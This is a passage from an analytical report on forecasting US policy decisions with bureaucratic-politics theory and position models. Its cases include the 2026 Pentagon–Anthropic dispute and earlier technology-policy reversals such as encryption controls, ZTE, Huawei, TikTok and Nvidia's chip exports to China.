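These conditions are useful only if a forecaster can tell in advance whether the president will get involved. Bendor and Hammond cite one systematic test, by Wilfred Kohl in 1975, which compared several models of how presidents work with their subordinates. Kohl found that officials bargained freely mainly when the president and his top aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. A forecaster can estimate the probability of approval with and without the president's involvement, then weight the two estimates by how likely he is to get involved. If there is a 30% chance that the president takes up an issue, a 50% chance that he then approves the measure, and an 80% chance that officials left to themselves would approve it, the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 71%. The chance that the president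 gets involved deserves as much research as the other two estimates.

The same check works outside Washington. *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (Hermann, 2001) reports on a scheme for identifying whether the power to commit a government lies with one leader, a single group, or a coalition of independent actors. Researchers applied it to 65 cases in 31 countries, and none found it impossible to use, though some had trouble with its distinctions. They were classifying decisions that governments had already made, which is much easier than classifying them beforehand.

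### Does office predict position?

Evidence is mixed on whether officials' jobs predict their opinions. If they did, a forecaster could list most of the factions from an organisation chart.

The most persuasive examples in favour are people who changed their minds after changing jobs. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Where You Sit Is Where You Stand* (2010) quotes several that the historian Ernest May collected. As home secretary in 1910, Winston Churchill led the attack on the navy minister Reginald McKenna's request for more ships. By 1913 the two men had swapped offices, and each argued the opposite case. As the US Army's chief of staff, George Marshall opposed using aid to push reforms on the Chinese government, then defended the idea as secretary of state. Because the person stays the same, these cases separate the effect of the job from the effect of character. But May picked them because they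 were striking, and nobody counted the officials who changed jobs and kept their opinions.

More demanding tests have not supported the maxim. Edward Rhodes (1994) studied the US Navy, whose chiefs come from its aviators, its surface sailors or its submariners. The maxim implies that spending should shift towards each new chief's own branch, but Rhodes found that it did not. Hoyt, reviewing this and other work, wrote that rigorous studies had found no link between officials' roles and their policy positions, which goes a little too far. When President Carter sent troops to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs backed the mission, while the secretary of state opposed it and resigned, as the maxim would suggest.

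Individual cases can support or contradict the idea that officials' positions follow from their offices. Marsh and Jones (2017), in *Breaking Miles' Law*, examined Hillary Clinton, who as secretary of state might have been expected to favour diplomacy but backed more troops for Afghanistan and intervention in Libya. Krasner had found the same reversal over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, when the defense secretary argued for talks and the secretary of state sided with the military. Several of Kennedy's crisis advisers, such as the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, held no office at the time that could have shaped their views.

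An agency's staff may be easier to predict than its chief. Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues (2012), in *Separated Powers in the United States*, surveyed federal officials and estimated the ideology of individual bureaucrats and whole agencies on the same scale as presidents and members of Congress. Such estimates can suggest which proposals an agency's staff will be slow to carry out. They do not show that working at an agency shapes officials' views, since people may choose agencies that already suit them.

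Allison and Zelikow dropped the strict version of the maxim in 1999 and said only that an official's position strongly influences what he or she wants. The AI factions of 2026 fit that weaker claim. Bessent, whose department looks after the banking system, worried about attacks on banks. But Pentagon officials took opposite sides, with Hegseth in favour of greater barriers and Emil Michael wary of regulation. Sacks helped stop a signing after he had given up his White House post. An organisation chart therefore gives a reasonable first guess at what officials will worry about, but their own statements are a better guide to which side they will take.

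### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what can happen when departments disagree and each has its own policy tools. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

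After negotiations failed, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. Instead, it turned to a rarely used supply-chain statute, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. A forecaster who had considered only the normal options of renegotiating a contract or letting it lapse would have missed the outcome. Forecasters can ask which little-used powers the angriest official holds, and whether anyone else has to agree before he uses them.

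Within weeks, other officials took the opposite approach. Wiles helped reopen communication with Anthropic after Bessent raised concerns about Mythos. Bessent became the person to call about the company, and Amazon went to him with worries about the safety of Anthropic's models. One of Axios' sources called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. In June, Commerce acted through its own channel, with the letter that put short-lived controls on two of Anthropic's models.

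The Pentagon, Treasury and Commerce never had to agree on one text. Each could act alone, so the government punished the company, consulted it and regulated it in the same half-year. In Allison's model, bargaining should produce a compromise, but he also allowed for this outcome, describing government behaviour as a collage of separate decisions that no single person designed. A forecaster should expect a softened document when rivals need each other's approval. Contradictory actions are more likely when each can act alone, and one department's conduct is then weak evidence of what the others will do.

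The courts added a further split. The company had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, provisionally blocked one designation. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

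Their final rulings differed too. Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record of its reasons as "slim". On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

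The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. A question that asked whether a court would strike down "the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic" could defensibly have been resolved yes in August and no in September. Anthropic has also asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases support only a modest increase in the probability of a rehearing, especially since Morse chose them for their resemblance to this one.

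### Delay, compromise and reopened decisions

The study of bureaucratic politics is most useful for forecasting delay. Each person who must clear a decision can hold it up, and an official who expects to lose has a strong reason to. Johnson postponed the missile-defence fight for most of a year by waiting on diplomacy. Allison observed that senior officials handle hundreds of issues at once and that deadlines force a matter to their attention. If rival factions both have a formal say and nothing forces a decision, a forecaster should move probability towards later dates. An upcoming summit, budget submission or ceremony is a reason to move some of it to earlier dates.

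The theory also helps predict a decision's wording. Officials who cannot defeat each other tend to settle on a text that both can defend, like McNamara's small system against China or the shortened access period in the June order on AI models. Before a decision, the strongest version any faction has proposed is usually less likely than the headlines suggest, as long as the rivals have to share a document and the president has not taken a side.

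Members of a losing faction usually keep their jobs, and they can try again when the evidence, the staff or the president's mood changes. In Rosati's account of the bargaining model, others may reverse or ignore even a president's own decision. Trump told all agencies to drop Anthropic, but within months his chief of staff was helping to restore contact. His staff may have worked around him, or he may have changed his mind, and either would have reopened the matter. Forecasters should therefore assign a lower probability to a measure still being in force in six months if its opponents remain in office and can undo it with one signature.

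None of this lets a forecaster predict which side will win. Allison described power as a mixture of bargaining advantages, the skill to use them, and other people's opinion of both, but he gave no way to measure it in advance. Anyone who had judged officials' influence by rank and office in mid-May 2026 would have put Wiles and Bessent well ahead of Sacks on the model-review order. That ranking would have been wrong on 21 May, when Trump called off the signing, and at least partly right twelve days later.

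## Estimating the outcome from positions, influence and stakes

The study of bureaucratic politics gives a forecaster a list of officials but no way to combine their positions into a prediction. Position models predict an outcome from what each actor wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. CIA analysts used one for years, and European scholars have tested several against real decisions.

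### Three numbers for each actor

This method places the possible outcomes on a line from 0 to 100, with the extremes at the ends, and gives each actor three numbers. An actor's position, *x*, is the point on the line it is asking for. Its influence, *c*, is how far it could persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Its stake, *s*, which most of the literature calls salience, is how readily it would drop other business to deal with this issue. *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)* (2015), a guide to an open set of modelling tools, uses a similar list.

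Multiplying an actor's influence (*c*) by their stake in the issue (*s*) gives the actor's weight, so a powerful official who does not care about the issue has little weight. The weights lead to two simple predictions.

The first estimate is the median. To find it, a forecaster lines the actors up by position, adds their weights from one end, and stops at the actor who takes the running total past half. The economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why this position should win. If everyone prefers options closer to their own position, the median beats any rival in a majority vote, because more than half the weight lies at the median or on the side away from the rival.

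The second is the weighted average:

prediction = sum of (*c* × *s* × *x*) ÷ sum of (*c* × *s*)

*Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reprints the numbers for a real negotiation in which ten European governments argued over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars.

| Delay wanted | Governments | Combined weight |
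|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | Britain, France, Italy | 33.6 |

The weighted average is 7.4 years. The median is 7, but only narrowly, because the first two groups hold 34.1 of the total weight of 67.7, just over half. If Britain's stake had been 94 instead of 90, the median would have jumped to 10 years, while the average would have moved by about a week. The choice between them depends partly on how people feel about losing. The economist McMurray notes that the median maximizes total satisfaction if each step away from an actor's wish hurts equally, while the average does so if large losses hurt disproportionately. The governments settled on 8.8 years, so both predictions were too low.

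### Rounds of challenge and concession

Both formulas treat positions as fixed, but Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built a model in which actors push each other along the line. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes the original version, which takes the same three inputs and considers every pair of actors in turn.

Actor A first asks what it would gain by demanding that B adopt A's position. With a probability equal to B's stake, B resists, and A wins the fight with probability *P*. Otherwise B gives in:

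gain from challenging = *s*(B) × [*P* × value of winning + (1 − *P*) × value of losing] + (1 − *s*(B)) × value of winning

*P* depends on third parties as well as on A and B. Each third party adds its weight to the side it is closer to, and the more strongly it prefers that side, the more it adds.

A then compares this with the value of leaving B alone. B may stay where it is or drift towards the median, which may help or hurt A. A challenges B if that looks better than waiting, and B makes the same calculation about A. If both expect to gain, they fight. If one expects to gain and the other to lose, the one expecting to lose concedes some or all of the distance between them. If neither expects to gain, nothing happens. Each actor then accepts the offer that moves it least, and the next round starts from the new positions.

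For the car negotiation, Bueno de Mesquita's model predicted 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments kept talking, and the actual figure fell between the two. But his former company owns the code and has not released it, so Scholz and colleagues rebuilt the model from his papers. Their version matched the direction of his published results for Belgium and France but failed badly on another published example. Its median also never settled, standing at 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 in the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The average stayed between 7.3 and 7.6 throughout.

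Some of the trouble Scholz and colleagues had came from *Q*, the probability that B stays put if nobody challenges it. They needed a value of 1 to reproduce the car results, while Bueno de Mesquita gives 0.5 as the default. Switching between the two values changed the kind of relationship Greece and Belgium had with the Netherlands. According to the forecasting blog Entropic Thoughts, small differences will probably often produce very different endings, so it suggests running the simulation many times and using the spread of results. That makes sense only if the spread is about right, which needs testing.

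### Three camps on one line

The positions in the dispute over the May 2026 order on AI models can be placed on a scale from 0 (no federal role) to 100 (mandatory licensing). Informal testing deals are at 20, a voluntary scheme ordered by the president is at 40, and compulsory tests before release are at 70. David Sacks is in one camp, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent are in a second, and Pete Hegseth is in a third. The numbers below are guesses made with knowledge of the outcome, so they can show how the method works but cannot test it.

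| Camp | Position | Influence | Stake | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | 10 | 60 | 90 | 5,400 |
| Wiles and Bessent | 40 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Hegseth | 80 | 70 | 50 | 3,500 |

The weighted average is (54,000 + 240,000 + 280,000) ÷ 14,900, or 38.5, and the median is 40. Both point to a voluntary scheme.

If one influence or stake value changes by up to 20 points, with values capped at 100, the average stays between 34 and 42 and the median stays at 40. If all the errors push the average in the same direction, it can fall to 26 or rise to 54, and the median can match the position of any of the three camps. A few specific changes are more plausible than errors all in one direction and would still affect the estimate.

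| Change to the estimates | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 40 |
| Sacks's influence is 100 | 33.0 | 40 |
| Sacks's influence and stake are both 100 | 31.8 | 10 |
| Hegseth's influence and stake are both 100 | 51.1 | 40 |
| Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg count as separate actors, each equal to Sacks | 26.5 | 10 |

The last row matters most in practice. Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied on the same side as Sacks, so a forecaster could reasonably have treated all three men as one actor. The choice of who counts as an actor can change the estimate more than any argument about how influential each one is.

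Bueno de Mesquita's formula gives Sacks only about a 36% chance of winning a fight with Wiles and Bessent, because Hegseth was closer to them than to him. Sacks stood to gain or lose 30 points on the line. With their stake at 60, there was a 40% chance that they would not resist, so his expected gain from a challenge was about 7 points. Waiting would have gained him nothing, since they already sat at the median. The formula therefore predicts that he would challenge them despite being weaker, as he did. If their stake had been 90, he would have expected to lose about 8 points and would have stayed quiet. This suggests that an opponent who cares intensely is more likely to challenge the leading camp when that camp is busy with other things.

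### Where one line fails

Hegseth's position of 80 is the least reliable number in the table. According to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, he and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Anthropic's Mythos, and an official described their aim as "to stop it ending up in China". A government could pursue that aim without testing models before Americans can use them, and testing alone wouldn't stop companies from selling them abroad.

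If Hegseth would have accepted a voluntary scheme at home, his position on the testing line is 40, and the average falls from 38.5 to 29. On a second line, from open foreign access to a complete ban, he would be close to the ban and have a high stake. Using two lines would also explain how Michael could press for restrictions in May and be wary of regulation by October, though he may have changed his mind.

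Two scales of positions fit the events of June better than one, because an average of the voluntary testing order and Commerce's controls on Anthropic's models would describe neither policy.

With two lines, camps can trade concessions on one for gains on the other. Hegseth could give way on testing in return for controls on access, and a separate calculation for each line would miss the bargain. Bueno de Mesquita warns that such side deals make his models less reliable. Black's argument also fails, because with two issues there is usually no package that beats every other. A forecaster can check for the problem by listing the actors in order on each line. If the order differs between the lines, they need separate questions.

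### The CIA's record

Most of the praise for position models goes back to Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst in US intelligence. He wrote about two programs, Policon and FACTIONS, in the CIA's internal journal *Studies in Intelligence*, and a 1995 book reprinted the article. Policon used Bueno de Mesquita's original model to calculate forecasts from country specialists' estimates of positions, influence and stakes.

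The headline figure for the model is about 90% accuracy in more than 1,700 cases. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that Feder's article gave the same 90% for the analysts who had provided the inputs. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half the result. Feder had separated forecasts that were roughly on target from those that hit the "bull's eye". The model hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and was right when it disagreed with them.

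If that is correct, the result is impressive because the program used only information the analysts had supplied. People may be better at describing who wants what than at predicting the outcome. But Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the assessments do not include an explanation of how accuracy was measured. The figures also do not show how often a forecast of no change would have been right.

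*Senturion* (Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues, 2006) describes a successor model that the National Defense University had been testing since 2002. Two of the paper's four authors were executives of the firm behind the model. The paper puts the accuracy of analysts at 45% to 65%, far below Feder's 90%. The two figures must rest on different definitions of accuracy, so neither is much use for judging the other's model. Senturion reportedly predicted growing Iraqi resistance to the American presence after the 2003 invasion, but overestimated European support for the operation. The paper attributes that error to entering France and Germany as single actors even though their leaders faced opposition at home. Counting a divided Pentagon as one vote is the same mistake. The paper also advises against forecasting more than about two years ahead, because the people who matter will have changed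 by then.

### The European Union tests

A fairer comparison would test several rival models on the same inputs across many decisions. Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König organised one and published it in 2006 as *The European Union Decides*. They broke 66 European Commission proposals, on subjects from tobacco warnings to student exchanges, into 162 disputed issues, each with its own scale.

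Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén report in *Evidence with insight*, the book's concluding chapter, that the weighted average of positions predicted better than models of voting procedure, models of vote trading, and Bueno de Mesquita's model of challenges. His model had done slightly better than the average in a smaller test in 1994, a result they now attribute to luck.

Bueno de Mesquita reanalyzed the data in 2011 with a new model. It adds a fourth input, resolve, which measures how strongly an actor prefers holding out to reaching a deal. It also lets actors learn during the rounds whether their rivals are bluffing. The figures below show each method's error in points on the 100-point scale, with every government given equal influence.

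| Method | Average miss, 162 issues | Median miss, 162 issues | Average miss, 9 further issues with data on resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of starting positions | 22.5 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| Median of starting positions | 28.2 | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| His original model | 30.2 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| His new model | 22.8 | 12.7 | 8.9 |

On the 162 issues, the original model did worse than the average, so its rounds of bargaining added error. The new model roughly tied with the average, and a different bargaining formula that other scholars tested in 2010 had an average error of 19.5. Bueno de Mesquita argues that his models are suited to conflict, not to the habitual cooperation of Brussels, and that the full data set lacked figures for resolve. On the nine issues that had those figures, the new model was clearly best. When he replaced them with 50 for everyone, its average error rose from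 8.9 to 22.2. The improvement therefore depends on experts' opinions about who would give way on nine issues, and those opinions already contain most of the forecast.

Arregui, Stokman and Thomson point out in *Bargaining in the European Union* that earlier tests had compared only final outcomes, so nobody had checked whether individual actors moved as the models predicted. A model can predict the outcome correctly but get those moves wrong, in which case its account of who will concede to whom deserves little trust.

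Schneider and colleagues explain the success of plain averaging by a habit of unanimity. European governments try to bring everyone along even when the rules let a majority win, because they may need the losing side as an ally later. Achen also showed that the weighted average comes close to the result predicted by a standard theory of cooperative bargaining if actors particularly dislike large losses and all regard failure to agree as a very bad outcome.

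The last condition does not hold for many American decisions on AI. Sacks had almost exactly what he wanted without an order, so he had little reason to compromise. An average should forecast better when all the factions need some document to be issued, such as a rule to replace one that has collapsed.

In the European results, the average missed by more than 14 points half the time. With a prediction of 38.5, a 14-point miss could put the outcome almost as low as informal testing deals or well beyond a voluntary scheme. If an average lands within about 15 points of the line between yes and no, a forecaster should be far from certain about the outcome.

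### Inputs, hindsight and missing forecasts

The experts who supply the inputs may already have an outcome in mind. An analyst who expects a voluntary order will tend to give its supporters high influence, and the model's forecast will then be the analyst's own opinion expressed as a seemingly precise number. In the European data, coders placed both the governments' positions and the final decision on each scale, and three-quarters of the outcomes fell on round multiples of ten. Feder's bull's-eye figures are the best evidence against this objection, since a model that only repeated its experts' views could not have been more precise than they were. A forecaster working alone can reduce the problem by writing down the inputs before thinking about the result, or by asking someone else to estimate each player's influence.

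Outsiders also cannot check most of the famous forecasts. The CIA has declassified a list of the questions it put to the model, but not when it asked them. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for scoring expert predictions, objected that 90% accuracy means little if the questions were easy, like forecasting no rain in Phoenix, and that averaging several experts already beats most individual ones. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) answers that the questions were hard, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, and that hundreds of his forecasts appeared in print before the events, including one that the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit would fail. Outsiders can check those published forecasts, though so far he has often done the checking himself.

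He also compared his new model with a forecast of no change. Using only data from 1980, he had the model project how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year to 2008. Predicting no change was more accurate through the 1980s, and the model was more accurate only from about 1990, when the Cold War ended. He ran the test around 2010, when the outcomes were already known, and took the rule for one input from a theory he had published the year before. Even at face value, the result is discouraging for questions that close in three months, because the model took a decade to beat a forecast of no change.

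### One final decider

A president does not decide by averaging his advisers' positions. TechCentral.ie reports that on 21 May Sacks phoned Trump and the order was called off, regardless of how much influence Wiles and Bessent had. The draft had also bypassed the usual review by other agencies, so many of the officials whose positions a forecaster might have included had no part in it.

One answer is to add the president as another actor with a very large weight. If that weight exceeds half the total, the median is his position, and the forecaster only needs to find out what it is. This works for a president with settled views, but not for one who has no position until somebody persuades him. After the cancellation, an official told Politico that the order was only delayed and could still be talked through with him.

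It is better to estimate the probability that he will take each camp's advice, starting from the weights. Sacks's camp holds 36% of the total weight, Wiles and Bessent 40%, and Hegseth 23%. If each camp's chance of winning equals its share, the expected outcome is 0.36 × 10 + 0.40 × 40 + 0.23 × 80, or 38.5 with unrounded shares. This always matches the weighted average because the formula is the same. A figure of 38.5 can therefore represent either a near-certain compromise or a lottery with no compromise, and the two lead to very different answers to a yes-or-no question.

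A forecaster can again weight the two cases by how likely the president is to get involved. For example, the forecaster might estimate a 40% chance that officials agree on a text among themselves and a 60% chance that the president picks a side. If officials agree, there might be an 80% chance of at least a voluntary scheme and a 5% chance of a mandatory one.

| Question | Officials settle it | President picks a side | Combined |
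|---|---|---|---|
| At least a voluntary scheme? | 80% | 64% | 70% |
| Mandatory review? | 5% | 23% | 16% |

Based on the average alone, 38.5, mandatory review would have seemed almost out of the question. Because the president may adopt one side's advice in full, it is unlikely but still worth including in the forecast.

The shares need adjusting for access. They should be higher for someone who can phone the president the night before a signing and lower for a department that has not seen the draft. Feder found that in parliamentary systems, a forecast far from the head of government's own position was a sign that the government might fall. A US president cannot lose office that way, so a large gap between the model's forecast and the president's known views more likely means that the model is wrong.

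The chance also depends on how many times the president considers the question. If Wiles and Bessent have a 40% chance of persuading the president each time and get two attempts before the deadline, their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The true figure is probably lower, since the president's reasons for refusing the first time may still apply and the other side can make its case again.

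## Past reversals in technology policy

A faction that wins a policy decision can see it reversed within weeks. To judge how long a decision will last, a forecaster needs examples of past decisions that governments withdrew, suspended or replaced with their opposite, and of some that they kept. The day counts below start when a government announced an action or told the company concerned. They end when it dropped, suspended or stopped enforcing the action, or promised licences it had been refusing. Officials often announce a reversal long before they change the law, so counts that ended with the legal change would often be longer.

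### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s American companies wanted to sell products that encrypted calls and messages so that nobody without the key could understand them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI feared losing the ability to intercept them. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton White House announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting phone calls. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, which would hand over their halves when police had legal authority for a wiretap.

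Most of the opposition to the Clipper chip came from outside the executive branch: computer companies, civil-liberties groups and some members of Congress. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the chip's key-copying feature and still use the encryption. Few people bought phones containing the chip. On 20 July 1994, 460 days after the chip was announced, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who was pushing a bill to loosen encryption exports, that the administration would look for alternatives for computer networks. Treating that letter as the end date is a judgement call, because Gore kept Clipper for phone calls and the federal standard behind it stayed on the books until 2015.

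The government took longer to relax its controls on encryption exports. Under a rule of 30 December 1996, companies could export medium-strength products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The FBI and NSA wanted to keep strict limits, while software companies and their allies in Congress argued that foreign competitors were already selling stronger products. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that cracked a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in under three days. The White House loosened the rules that September, promised further changes in September 1999, and on 14 January 2000 let companies export retail products of any strength after a one-time technical review. The 1996 conditions had lasted 1,110 days, and the ban on sales to embargoed countries remained in place.

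Both retreats took more than a year, and signs of each appeared beforehand. A forecaster who was asked every month in 1997 whether the controls would end that month would have been right to say no each time.

### ZTE, Huawei and TikTok

Reversals came much faster once presidents began to treat restrictions on Chinese companies as something they could trade. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. On 16 April 2018 the Commerce Department announced that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and by 9 May it had stopped its main operations.

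Commerce's enforcement officials and many members of Congress wanted the ban on ZTE to stand. Trump was in trade talks with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and on 13 May he tweeted that they were working to get ZTE back into business. Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, after 88 days. In return, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put $400 million more in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by Commerce. Commerce could also activate a suspended ten-year ban if ZTE broke the terms. In June the Senate had passed a defence bill that would have restored the original ban, but negotiators from the two chambers removed that provision.

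On 15 May 2019 Commerce announced that it was putting the Chinese network company Huawei on its export blacklist, so American suppliers would need licences to sell to it. Rural American phone companies relied on Huawei equipment, and five days later Commerce issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing Huawei networks and phones running for 90 days. National security adviser John Bolton and others wanted a hard line, while Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and the chip industry wanted generous licensing. After meeting Xi on 29 June, Trump said American companies could keep selling to Huawei.

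Huawei is still on Commerce's list, though a forecaster who had just watched the ZTE case might well have expected its removal within months. Commerce renewed Huawei's temporary licence five times, then let it lapse on 13 August 2020. By then it had extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. A forecast question about whether Commerce would renew the licence would have resolved yes five times and then no, while one about whether it would remove Huawei from the list would have resolved no throughout.

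Trump had also turned against a TikTok ban that he once favoured. He had ordered one in August 2020, but courts blocked it and President Biden revoked it the following June. Congress passed its own law in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline for a sale, and TikTok briefly shut itself down. Trump, who by then had a large following on the app, paused enforcement the day after the deadline and extended the pause four times that year. The sale of the American business to a group including the software company Oracle closed on 22 January 2026, 368 days after the deadline. Congress did not repeal the law, and the sale at least formally met its main requirement, that the Chinese owner give up control.

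### A change of president

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its strongest clause required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Bargaining among officials played little part, because the two sides were parties that took turns in power. Before November 2024, forecasting the revocation mostly meant forecasting the election. Some of what agencies had built under the order survived, including the testing unit that became CAISI.

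Five days before Biden left office, his Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips worldwide and to export the weights of the most advanced AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work). American industry and foreign governments protested. On 13 May, 118 days after publication, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it.

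The rule was formally still in effect a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found that Commerce was acting as if it had rescinded the rule but had taken none of the steps needed to do so. GAO also concluded that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce also had difficulty replacing the old rule. In July 2025, Morgan and Burgess's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, published by the news site Semafor, reported that there might be no replacement. BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows such filings.

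BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 673 days after publishing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that BIS removed the controls on model weights but kept one of the rule's licence exceptions and a provision on foreign-made chips. The rescinding rule also required new licences for chips going to data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

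BIS (2026) described that rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally name someone else as the writer of their own regulations. Commerce probably wanted the industry to blame Treasury and the Council for the rule, though it has not explained the wording.

### Nvidia's chips and the truce with China

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI processor, to stay within Washington's limits on sales to China. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion worth of H20s in case Washington barred them too. WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* reported in early April that officials who wanted tighter controls were pressing for a ban, but BIS was short of staff and the process was running late. It also reported that the White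 House had dropped the idea after a dinner at Trump's Florida club. That same week, on 9 April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all. The company took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock.

The reversal took 96 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later the company announced that the government had assured it of licences, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China. Observers have offered several explanations, including Huang's hard lobbying. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Semafor that "the tech side has the upper hand" over the China hawks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly justified the reversal by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia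 Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025).

The most persuasive explanation is the trade truce. China had stopped exporting rare-earth metals that American car makers and defence firms needed, and Washington wanted the exports to resume. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) describes how, as part of the negotiations, Commerce also gave way on the chip-design software and aircraft parts it had blocked in late May. The software companies regained their permissions on 2 July, after about 40 days, without anything like Huang's visit to the White House. When several restrictions on one country are lifted within two weeks of each other, negotiations with that country are probably the common cause.

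Nvidia did not regain the Chinese market for its H20 chips. In August it agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales in exchange for the licences. Chinese officials meanwhile summoned its executives to explain whether the chips posed security risks, and Beijing soon reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying them, according to an AFP timeline in Malay Mail.

The H200, a far stronger chip, came next. Since October 2022, BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to sell chips that powerful to China. In November 2025 Lutnick said Trump would make the decision himself after listening to "lots of different advisers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). The options ranged from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market and overwhelming Huawei. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia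 H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations as saying that Trump saw little security risk because Huawei already sold systems of comparable performance. Trump announced his approval on 8 December, 1,158 days after the October 2022 rule.

In this case, a regulation followed quickly. From 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China case by case (Federal Register, 2026). A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, shipments to China could not exceed half of what the maker had sold to American customers, and the exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order.

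Sales were slow to follow. In April, Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had sold none because Beijing wanted its companies to invest in domestic chips, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. By May, BIS had approved more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that all were listed as "Approved, not shipped". In July, the head of BIS still described the quantity in China as very small, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter, but disclosed in November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). For at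 least half a year, a forecasting question about approval would have had the opposite answer to one about deliveries.

### The affiliates rule

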